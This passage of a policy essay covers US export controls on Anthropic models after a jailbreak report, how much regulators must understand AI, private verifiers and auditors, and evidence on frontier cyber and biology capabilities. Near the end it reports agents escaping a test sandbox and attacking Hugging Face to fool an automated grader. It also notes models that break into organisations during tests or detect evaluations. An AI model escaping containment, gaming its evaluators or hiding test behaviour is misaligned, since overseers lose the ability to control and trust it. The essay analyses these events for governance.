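Stamos also organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. It had more than 40 signatures by Sunday evening and nearly 150 within days, from people at companies including Adobe, Zoom, Sophos and Nvidia. The signatories argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders while attackers could keep using others. They asked for AI rules based on scientific evidence, made democratically and enforced fairly. Many of them work for companies that use such models or sell security products, so they had an interest in the outcome, but they also knew security work better than most officials.

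The letter's signatories wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, yet also that losing them badly hurt defenders. These claims are hard to reconcile. If other models were nearly as good, defenders could have switched to those for a few weeks, and if Mythos was much better, the government had more reason to worry about who could use it. Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security start-up, told SC Media that the letter's statements contradicted each other, and noted that most defenders had no access to Mythos. Davi Ottenheimer, who opposed the order, criticised some signatories for playing down abilities that they had earlier called a threat.

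The signatories could reply that the behaviour in Amazon's report was common, while the restricted Mythos models were better at harder work. Some evidence supports this. Mozilla said that an earlier Mythos model had helped it identify 271 vulnerabilities that it fixed in one version of Firefox, while work with an older Anthropic model had uncovered 22 security-sensitive bugs in a previous version. The comparison is rough, since the two efforts may have differed in size. But if it is broadly right, restricting Mythos 5 probably hurt defenders more than restricting Fable 5 did, although the published complaints were mostly about Fable 5.

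The restrictions also hurt other countries. The Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that US military bases in countries such as Japan depend on local power, water and communications, so the United States benefits when its allies can find flaws in their own systems.

James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, thought people exaggerated both the danger and how much the ban reduced it. He argued that other countries already had similar hacking abilities, and that the controls mainly showed foreign customers that American suppliers were unreliable. He would rather the government required organisations to use AI tools to make their software and networks more secure.

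### How the restrictions ended

Anthropic's technical staff arrived in Washington on Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. Press accounts at the time reported that officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass. According to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026), Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, took part in later talks while Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction.

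On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to more than 100 US companies and government agencies. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that he removed the licence requirement for the institutions on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The government restored the version with fewer safeguards first. This makes sense if vetting customers protects better than filtering requests, but foreign partners still had to wait.

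The department lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, and that what got through was not detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, a user who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting past the classifier at least once, though that many attempts might draw attention to the account.

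The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't say how many more, but as with phishing filters, even a low error rate would affect many honest users. If one coding request in 10,000 were malicious, a classifier that caught 99% of malicious requests and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless ones would block about 100 harmless requests for every malicious one.

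When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities and produce the same exploit demonstration. If Anthropic's tests were right, the fix did little to stop attackers from doing this kind of work, because they could use Opus 4.8 or a Chinese model instead. Its main benefit would be making it harder to use the technique as a first step towards Fable 5's more dangerous abilities.

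Moussouris had predicted that any fix would slow down defenders, and in her second post for Luta Security she argued that this one had. Organisations that did not qualify for Mythos, such as a small hospital without a place in Project Glasswing, would suffer most, because they would get a weaker model whenever their defensive work set off the classifier.

Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic said the researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, testers in Lutnick's own department thought highly of the safeguards he had treated as a reason for emergency controls. But they may have reached that view only after the order, and strong safeguards can still have a flaw.

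### A scale for jailbreaks

Part of the dispute arose because nobody had agreed on how serious a jailbreak had to be before a developer should withdraw a model. Anthropic proposed a scale for judging this, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how much more the user can do than with existing tools, including weaker models.
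- **Breadth:** how many different attack tasks the technique unlocks.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little skill and effort a person needs to turn the result into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily other people can find or obtain the technique.

Based on Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low for capability gain and breadth. It would probably also score low for ease of weaponization, because the researchers needed several manual steps. Its discoverability score would have risen sharply in the week after the order, when the dispute made the technique widely known.

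The scale would have given officials and Anthropic something more specific to argue about than whether the jailbreak was "serious". But even with a score, someone still has to decide whether it justifies a warning, a repair or a recall, and whether a low-scoring technique might later lead to a worse one. The companies drafting the scale also have an interest in a high bar for recalls. Capability gain is the criterion most open to dispute, because the result depends on which other models the tester tries and how hard they work to get results from them.

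Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, to report significant jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It called for binding rules that applied equally to all frontier developers.

### OpenAI's limited release

The order also affected OpenAI, which it did not name. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released a preview of its new model, GPT-5.6, only to selected partners the US government had approved. It had planned a wider launch but delayed it at the administration's request. According to CNA, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he didn't like the government choosing the customers.

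OpenAI agreed without a public order, written criteria or a published evaluation of GPT-5.6. A person familiar with the Anthropic dispute had predicted this to Axios, calling the export order "a de-facto licensing regime" because companies would not want to defy the White House. Pre-release testing was still formally voluntary under US policy, but OpenAI had just watched the government force its rival's best models offline and could hardly treat a request as optional.

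In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, experts warned that developers might try to avoid punishment by removing abilities that defenders rely on. Such removals may do more lasting damage to security than the 18 days of controls. Nobody has measured this, or counted the flaws that went unrepaired during the shutdown or the attacks it prevented.

### Did officials misunderstand the technology?

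The best evidence that officials misunderstood the technology is their reported demand for guardrails that nobody could bypass. Experts widely agree that every current model is vulnerable to some jailbreak, so a government that insisted on such guardrails would have to ban them all. But the reports of this demand come from press accounts of private talks, and officials may have asked for more than they expected to get. They eventually accepted a classifier that blocks one technique most of the time.

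A lack of time could explain much of what happened. According to Anthropic's source, the government issued its 90-minute deadline only a day after Jassy's call to Bessent. By Friday night, Anthropic said it had confirmed that other public models could do the same work. If so, a competent government team with the Amazon report could probably have confirmed this over the weekend. The harder decision was whether to leave Fable 5 running in the meantime, which depends on how much harm one thinks a few days of access could do.

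Politics is also a plausible explanation for the order. In March, the Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of Anthropic's "lack of seriousness" over the jailbreak, and the administration dismissed Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" without addressing her technical argument. Sacks denied that the earlier disputes had anything to do with the order. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as an uneasy truce.

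A rule about nationality is a strange way to deal with a faulty safeguard, but the law gave the department some room to be precise. On 26 June, the department used it to exempt a list of trusted institutions. It could have done that two weeks earlier for at least the American members of Project Glasswing. Officials had already reviewed many of the programme's members. An exemption would have kept Mythos 5 available to vetted defenders while the government examined the jailbreak in the public model, and it would not have required anyone to understand how a classifier works.

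More technical knowledge would therefore have helped with only part of the decision. Someone familiar with security teams would have known that they often need a proof of concept, and someone who knew how to evaluate models would have tried the same task on GPT-5.5 before singling out Fable 5. Neither would necessarily have opposed the controls on Mythos 5 if the government had good evidence that the wrong people were using it. The National Security Agency has many people who understand hacking, and it had reportedly wanted export controls before Amazon found anything.

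## How much must a regulator understand, and can it borrow the rest?

Officials had only hours to decide what to do about Fable 5. Legislators usually have months, so they can choose a kind of rule that suits what the regulator knows. They can leave the hardest technical questions to a developer's engineers, to a court or to outside testers, but the regulator still needs some way to tell whether the answers are right.

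### Five ways to write a rule

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) sorts regulation by how much it leaves to the company. A *prescriptive* rule tells the company what to do. A *performance standard* sets a result and lets the company decide how to reach it. A *management-based* rule makes the company assess its own risks, then write and follow a plan for dealing with them. Legislators can also ban the harmful outcome itself, as criminal law does, or require a licence.

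Any of the five could be aimed at the extortionist who uses an AI model to break into a hospital's network, but each demands different knowledge:

| Rule | Example | What officials must know when they write or apply it | What they must find out later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on the harmful outcome | Unauthorised access and extortion are crimes | Very little about AI | Who did it, and how to prove it |
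| Performance standard | The model must refuse 95% of a set of attack requests | Which requests matter, and what failure rate is tolerable | Whether the model passes, and whether the developer gamed the test |
| Prescribed method | The developer must run a particular kind of filter | Which filters work, and whether they will still work next year | Whether the developer installed the filter |
| Management-based rule | The developer must write and follow a plan to prevent such attacks | What a competent plan contains | Whether staff follow the plan, and whether it works |
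| Licence | The developer may not release the model without approval | What the model can do, and whether its safeguards hold | Whether anything important has changed since approval |

A rule that prescribes a method is the hardest of these to write and perhaps the easiest to enforce. An inspector can confirm that a developer runs the required filter, but the rule's writers must know beforehand that the filter will stop attackers. A management-based rule is much easier to write but harder to enforce, because a long, well-presented plan may still be bad. The choice between them therefore partly determines whether the regulator needs its experts more when writing the rule or when enforcing it.

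Licensing requires the regulator to know a great deal from the start. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) groups licensing with bans as precautionary tools, which are based on avoiding unproven technologies. The regulator can put the burden of proof on the developer, but its officials still have to judge the proof before anyone can use the model.

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has studied these choices in many industries. He doubts that prescriptive rules can work for AI. In *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), he argued that regulators will almost surely never have the capacity to tell companies exactly how to design, train and use their algorithms.

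*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) gives the example of a rule that bars developers from using any data on race. A model could still discriminate by postcode, which often correlates with race, and the rule might prevent the developer from checking whether it did.

Performance standards suit products with one job, such as an AI-assisted brake, which a regulator can test like any other brake. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, contrast the brake with a general-purpose model that a restaurant uses to take orders. If the restaurant later uses the model to answer customers' questions about allergies, a mistake could kill someone, and a standard written for taking orders would not cover that use. A regulator that relied on performance standards would have to anticipate each such use and find a way to test it.

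### Leaving the plan to the company

Coglianese and Crum prefer management-based rules. A developer would repeatedly have to list what could go wrong with its model, decide how to prevent it, test whether the precautions worked and revise the plan. Regulators or independent auditors would check both the plan and the company's records. The EU's requirements for high-risk systems and California's SB 53 have much of this structure.

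This approach has worked elsewhere. Coglianese and Crum cite research finding that toxic air pollution fell in US states that made factories plan how to prevent it, and that foodborne illness fell after food companies had to plan for safety. Officials could measure those results by counting emissions and illnesses, but they can't count the catastrophes that an AI developer's plan has prevented, so a bad plan for a rare disaster might look fine for years.

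The two authors also discuss a self-driving test car that killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona in 2018. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but couldn't classify her, and the human driver was allegedly watching television on her phone. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more night testing. The reviewer would have needed to know enough about such cars to notice what the plan had left out.

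A management-based rule therefore reduces what the regulator has to know but doesn't eliminate it. Coglianese and Crum argue that officials would no longer need detailed knowledge of every company's AI tools, but they conclude that regulators of general-purpose AI will need good funding and top talent even more than other regulators do. They warn that without continuing oversight, companies may produce the required documents without changing anything.

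They would still allow prescriptive rules for well-understood problems. For example, a regulator could require chatbots to give a crisis line number to anyone who asks how to harm themselves. Officials can write that rule without knowing how a chatbot works.

### What courts have to know

To punish misuse, which looks like the least demanding option, investigators have to link a login to a person, rule out that someone else was using his stolen account, and preserve the evidence so that a court will accept it. The GTG-1002 campaign showed that much of that evidence may be in a developer's private logs. In a US federal court, a judge also has to decide whether an expert's methods are reliable before a jury hears his testimony.

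Victims who sue the developer also face the problem of proving causation. Coglianese and Crum point out that responsibility might lie with the model's developer, the source of its training data, a company that adapted it or the person who used it. A model can also behave in ways nobody would have expected, which makes it hard to show that the harm was foreseeable.

A court might need to know as much about capability as a licensing official. Suppose 100 extortionists each attack a hospital. With a new model, 90 succeed, but 60 would have succeeded with older tools. The model made the difference in 30 of the 90 break-ins, so the chance that it did so in any particular case is one in three. Civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, so if the hospitals sued separately and had no better evidence, all of them could lose. If only 40 extortionists would have succeeded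 with older tools, the chance rises to 50 in 90, or 56%, and all the hospitals could win.

The outcome depends on how good the older tools were, which is also what officials and Anthropic disagreed about in the Fable 5 dispute. Some courts might hold a developer responsible for contributing to harm that would have happened anyway, but they would still need evidence of what the model contributed.

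Courts have a practical advantage: they borrow expertise one case at a time, so the state doesn't have to keep a permanent staff of specialists. But each side usually pays for its own experts, and a large developer can afford more of them than a hospital can. The developer also knows its own model better than any expert the hospital could hire.

### Who should have the expertise?

Many researchers think regulators need technical staff to regulate AI well. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) argue in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that policymakers often lack the information to judge when to intervene and which measures would work. *Foundations for the Future* (2021) adds that an institution that can't verify claims about what is technically possible may hand much of its influence to those who can.

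In 2016, *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* already called expertise the most important thing governments could acquire to govern AI sensibly. It recommended copying ARPA-E, a US energy research agency that is legally allowed to hire top people quickly at competitive salaries. Ordinary government hiring is slow, and AI companies pay far more than the government does.

Others think officials don't need to know much about AI because they can rely on existing law. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025), a think tank, took this position in comments to the White House and warned that detailed rules can ban useful applications while missing harmful ones. The 2013 Wassenaar definition, which covered people who reported software flaws, supports this warning.

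In the same comments, the International Center for Law & Economics argued that waiting has value because regulators learn more over time. That argument is good when mistakes are small and visible, but weaker for a capability that could do enormous harm on its first misuse. Regulators also learn from waiting only if someone tells them what has gone wrong. The EU's AI Act tries to ensure this by requiring developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, from the Institute for Law & AI, says this duty helps keep regulators informed, but that its scope is uncertain because it depends so much on how "serious incident" is defined.

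Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said he would much rather have AI companies define reasonable boundaries themselves, because officials lack the knowledge to do it. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* replied that social media companies had made the same request for 20 years, and that the results included invasions of privacy and the spread of lies. Companies may understand their models better than officials do, but that knowledge doesn't give them a reason to protect other people from those models.

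A middle position is that governments can hire outside experts if officials know enough to use them. *Assessing the State of AI Policy* (2024) recommends that legislators rely on experts but also have a minimal understanding of AI themselves. It is hard to decide how much understanding is enough, but the organisations that now provide expertise to governments offer some evidence.

### What three public bodies can do

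The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU each have a public body that studies frontier models, but none has both many experts and strong legal powers.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration changed its name and purpose in 2025. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and can't force a company to hand over a model or delay a release. In January 2026, Congress set aside up to $10 million for it. CAISI's researchers still helped review the safeguards on Fable 5, so a small staff without formal powers can matter when a developer wants the government's approval.

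The UK AI Security Institute is much larger, with a budget of £66 million for 2025–26 and more than 100 technical staff. It has tested many frontier models before release, but it too depends on developers' cooperation. A developer that disliked the institute's findings could refuse to let it test the next model.

The EU's AI Office has the legal powers that the other two lack. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many work on other matters, and its evaluation unit began enforcement with only 36. The Commission has therefore sought outside help, advertising contracts in 2025 worth about €9 million for technical work on risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

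These bodies aren't directly comparable, because the AI Office has to enforce a law and the others mainly do research and testing. But the British institute, which probably has the most experience of testing models, has no power to act on what it finds. The AI Office could remove a model from the European market based on tests it has barely begun to run.

### California's verifiers

California decided to have private organisations do much of the checking. Under SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, the state will designate *independent verification organisations*, auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The law gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026).

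The agency must consider whether a verifier has enough technical staff and is independent of the companies it assesses. Those companies may pay a verifier market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. Developers don't have to hire a verifier. If a developer hires one and is later sued, a court can consider the audit, but the audit doesn't settle the case.

Earlier drafts would have given the verifiers more power. The January 2026 version would have had them certify AI models that met requirements they had set themselves, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. A mid-year version would also have created a state commission on AI safety standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law includes neither the certification role nor the commission.

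The Government Operations Agency mostly runs the state's own administration, so it needs outside experts even to decide which other experts to rely on. The law requires it to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Including competitors is sensible, because a company has little reason to accept weak criteria that would help a rival's favourite auditor qualify. But all the companies might prefer criteria that are easy to meet.

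A companion law, AB 1405, deals with dishonest auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 only people on a state registry may sell audits of whether AI companies have the internal controls that state law requires. Auditors must decline work where they have a conflict of interest, anyone can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) analysis estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, which is close to what Congress allotted to CAISI.

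Illinois went further than SB 813 by requiring outside audits in its own frontier AI law, SB 315. That gives auditors steady work, but it also makes their quality matter more, because a developer that would rather not be audited will look for the least demanding auditor.

### The case for private verification

Dean Ball, who opposed regulating models in 2024, has become one of the main supporters of private verification. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, written after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, he rejected a licensing agency like the one that approves medicines. He argued that the risks of general-purpose AI are too varied for one agency to understand, and that licensing would concentrate too much power in a body that both the AI industry and its opponents would pressure.

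He proposed a network of private organisations that would inspect the largest developers and check their claims about safeguards. These organisations could also answer federal officials' questions about national security. He named three existing groups: METR, Apollo Research and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. He also wanted the government to fund CAISI's own tests for national-security risks, so private experts would supplement public ones.

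Ball is right that several verifiers can cover more subjects than one agency, and that a mistake by one of them would do less damage. But his proposal leaves open who pays the verifiers and who chooses them.

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) argues that governments face a "technical deficit", because they struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones, and a "democratic deficit", because relying on industry standards lets private companies make choices that belong to the public. It proposes that elected governments set the goals and license private regulators to achieve them, and that AI companies be required to buy services from one of these regulators. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be subject to this requirement.

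Governments would then have to measure whether each private regulator was achieving its goals. That is easier than regulating every developer directly if the goal is something like fewer cases of fraud. If the goal is to prevent a pandemic that has never happened, the government would still have to judge plans and tests.

How an auditor is paid can make a large difference to what he reports. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported illegal emissions as legal. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the state's regulator to change this system for some factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory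 met the standard, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

California's law bars paying verifiers based on their results, but lets a developer choose its verifier and hire a different one the next year. A strict verifier could therefore lose customers without anyone breaking the law. Adopting the Gujarat reforms would require the state to assign verifiers and collect the fees, which takes little technical knowledge. Repeating the tests would take more knowledge, though the state could pay a second verifier to do it.

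### Evaluators inside the company

An outside tester who sees a model shortly before its release may find a problem too late to fix it easily. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Embedded evaluators could see models that a company uses internally, question its engineers and notice if it quietly drops a scheduled safety test.

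An investigation that summer showed how dependent such evaluators can become on AI developers. In July, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR investigated. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, posted by Senator Jerry McNerney's office, METR's work used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI gave it. METR did the analysis with a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack.

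METR's findings were unflattering to OpenAI, and the company's funding doesn't make them wrong. But the investigation depended on OpenAI's money and records, and the company could refuse next time. A government could pay instead, though at that price 25 investigations would use up CAISI's $10 million.

US nuclear regulation uses a stronger version of the same idea. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every operating plant, where they have a legal right to go almost anywhere. It moves them to another site after at most seven years so they don't get too close to the people they inspect. AI developers have so far made only voluntary promises, and evaluators would need their permission to stay.

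### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

A regulator can borrow expertise from the company it regulates. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, has long let some Boeing employees approve parts of the company's aircraft on the agency's behalf. By the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 people worked in this programme at Boeing, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them.

The Boeing 737 MAX had a new system, MCAS, that relied on a single sensor and could push the plane's nose down without the pilot's command. When that sensor failed on a Lion Air flight in 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in 2019, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

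Later investigations found that important information about MCAS had either not reached the FAA or not reached the engineers there who needed it. In a simulator test in 2012, one of Boeing's pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and he described the result as catastrophic. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that Boeing had withheld this from the FAA. Boeing also made MCAS much more powerful during development. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that some FAA flight-test staff knew about this change, but key engineers responsible for certifying the plane did not.

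In a 2016 company survey of Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. In 2020, Congress gave the FAA more control over who could do this work and made it illegal to interfere with the people doing it.

Planes had become very safe under delegation, and the FAA could never have employed enough engineers to check every part. Its mistake was to delegate the assessment of a new and dangerous feature without keeping enough of its own experts focused on it. An AI regulator could reasonably let developers check most of their own work if it did the assessments itself where an error would be disastrous. It would need people who could recognise which assessments those are.

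### Volkswagen and the emissions test

The US Environmental Protection Agency had more control over Volkswagen than the FAA had over MCAS. It set a pollution limit and specified the laboratory test, so it didn't have to rely on Volkswagen's opinion of its own cars. Volkswagen cheated by programming its diesel cars to recognise the test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The cars cut their emissions during the test but released up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road.

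Outsiders found the problem. A non-profit group, the International Council on Clean Transportation, gave researchers at West Virginia University about $70,000 to measure emissions from diesel cars on the road. Two of the three cars they tested were Volkswagens, and both greatly exceeded the limit. The results came out in 2014.

The outside researchers' cheap test raised the suspicion, but they couldn't explain the results or make Volkswagen explain them. California's Air Resources Board, which has its own laboratory and engineers, repeated the tests and rejected the company's explanations for more than a year. Volkswagen confessed only in September 2015, after the regulators had used their legal power to withhold approval of its diesel models for the next year.

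European authorities had less excuse for missing the fraud. The European Parliament's inquiry concluded in 2017 that officials had known for about a decade that diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, but none of them had looked for cheating software.

Some AI models can also detect when someone is testing them, and unlike Volkswagen's cars, they may do so without anyone having programmed them to. The equivalent of a road test would be to compare the model's behaviour in evaluations with its behaviour in records of real use, with protections for users' privacy. A regulator would need access to the developer's logs and someone who could tell a meaningful difference from an accidental one.

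### Can a regulator's own experts be captured?

*Regulatory capture* occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. According to *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), companies usually capture agencies by lobbying, hiring former regulators and helping to write the rules. High compliance costs can also protect large developers, because only they can afford them.

Regulators that rely on industry for technical knowledge are easier to capture. A developer that wants a weak rule doesn't have to bribe anyone if nobody else involved can say what a stronger rule would break. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies were calling for regulation at the time, and Anthropic soon promoted a bill it had drafted itself. Their proposals may be good, but an agency without its own experts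 would struggle to find the clauses that mainly help the companies.

Hiring experts only partly solves the problem. An AI specialist in government may hope to work later for one of the developers she tests, since they pay much better. Her managers can also ignore her. The House investigation of the 737 MAX found that FAA managers overruled the agency's own technical experts after Boeing objected to the experts' decisions.

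Politicians can redirect experts too. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* cites the conversion of the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI as evidence that a government's goals may diverge from safety. An agency can also have its own mission, as the NSA did when it kept exported encryption weak.

These are good reasons to limit what any one group of experts can decide, but not to keep an agency ignorant, because an ignorant agency faces the same pressures and is less likely to notice them. Some protections require no knowledge of AI. A regulator can publish its experts' advice so that outsiders can see when managers overrule it, and it can make staff wait before joining a company they have tested. California considered a waiting period for private auditors. Earlier drafts of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, but according to CalMatters' summary,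 the ban in the final law applies only during the audit.

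## Which controls on frontier capabilities are justified even when regulators know little?

A control on AI capabilities might be justified even though the officials who run it know little about AI. It might also be justified even though punishing misuse is usually better. Either claim can be true without the other. An official who knew nothing about AI could enforce a law requiring a warning label on every chatbot, but that is no reason to prefer labels to prosecuting fraud. A ban on any model with more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe would address a danger that prosecution can't, but hardly anyone could say which models it covered.

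To satisfy both claims, a control must address harm that punishment handles badly because nobody can repair the damage, or identify or catch the offender. It must also do little harm if officials make mistakes with it. How many controls qualify depends on how dangerous the models are, and the evidence on that is uneven.

### Attacks on a simulated company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

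A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones six times out of ten. It had also completed a second simulated network, which no earlier model had completed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones three times out of ten.

These networks were easier targets than many real ones. Nobody was defending them, they lacked some common security tools, and the model wasn't penalised for setting off alarms. It also started with network access. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended organisations once it was inside, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. The finding still matters for the hospital and the extortionist, since many small hospitals probably have weak defences. Police already struggle to catch hackers, and a model that does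 20 hours of skilled work by itself lets more people become hackers.

The institute has also revised its estimate of how fast this is changing. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of hacking task the best models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every eight months. By February, its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too. Over a year, task length would grow about 2.8 times at the earlier rate and almost six times at the later one. AISI warns that only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the two newest models complete nearly all of them, so the tasks can barely measure how good those models are.

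If full-time testers had to revise their estimate that much in three months, a less skilled regulator should avoid controls that depend on correct forecasts of capabilities.

### Novices in a laboratory

The evidence on biology is less alarming. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete tasks resembling the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models' safety classifiers were off. Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks.

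That doesn't show that AI was useless, because with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI users also tended to get further before they failed, though both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource.

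AI helped novices far more with work on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets where the two groups could be compared, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. Both studies used models from about the same period, so the difference in results probably comes from the tasks. Keeping cells alive takes practice, so good advice helps less with it than with answering questions.

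Neither study measured how much AI helps people who are already skilled. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, argues that such help matters more for the gravest risks. Newer models may also help novices more. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold benefit.

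The laboratory trial gave regulators little reason to keep the models of mid-2025 away from novices, but it did justify paying for a larger trial with newer models. In the meantime, regulators have reason to prefer precautions that would be worthwhile whether AI leaves a novice's chances of success unchanged or multiplies them by five.

### An attack that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for a hacking test and run it in an environment that should have kept them off the internet, but the agents found ways to communicate with each other, got out and attacked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". This was not misuse, because nobody intended any harm.

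Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

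Investigators from METR and Redwood Research concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer would grade their test answers, so that they could fool it. OpenAI said its own scorer didn't run the check the agents were trying to evade, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic found that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, and that two of those organisations had not noticed.

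Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that a developer might still be liable under US hacking law, which covers a person who intentionally enters a computer without permission and recklessly causes damage. A company might count as reckless if it turned off safeguards, told a model to exploit security flaws and left it some connection to the outside world. The three are lawyers whose firm advises companies on such cases, and they note that no court has ruled on the question. Recklessness is enough only for the damage, so a prosecutor would still have to show intentional access, which would be difficult because OpenAI intended its agents to stay where they were.

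The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asked how the case differed from the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988 and for which its creator, Robert Morris, was convicted. One difference is that Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, even if he didn't mean it to do so much damage.

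British law raises the same problem. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) notes that the basic offence of computer misuse requires intent to gain access. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* suggests that the law may not cover a company that negligently or recklessly releases a system that can do such harm.

The breach is therefore good evidence that laws against misuse don't cover everything, but weaker evidence that governments should restrict capabilities. The victim eventually knew whom to blame, and OpenAI could probably pay for the damage, since the agents reached only five datasets of customer content. Ordinary liability works fairly well under those conditions, but it would work much less well if agents did irreparable harm or their developer never admitted they were its own.

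### Do controls matter if capabilities spread anyway?

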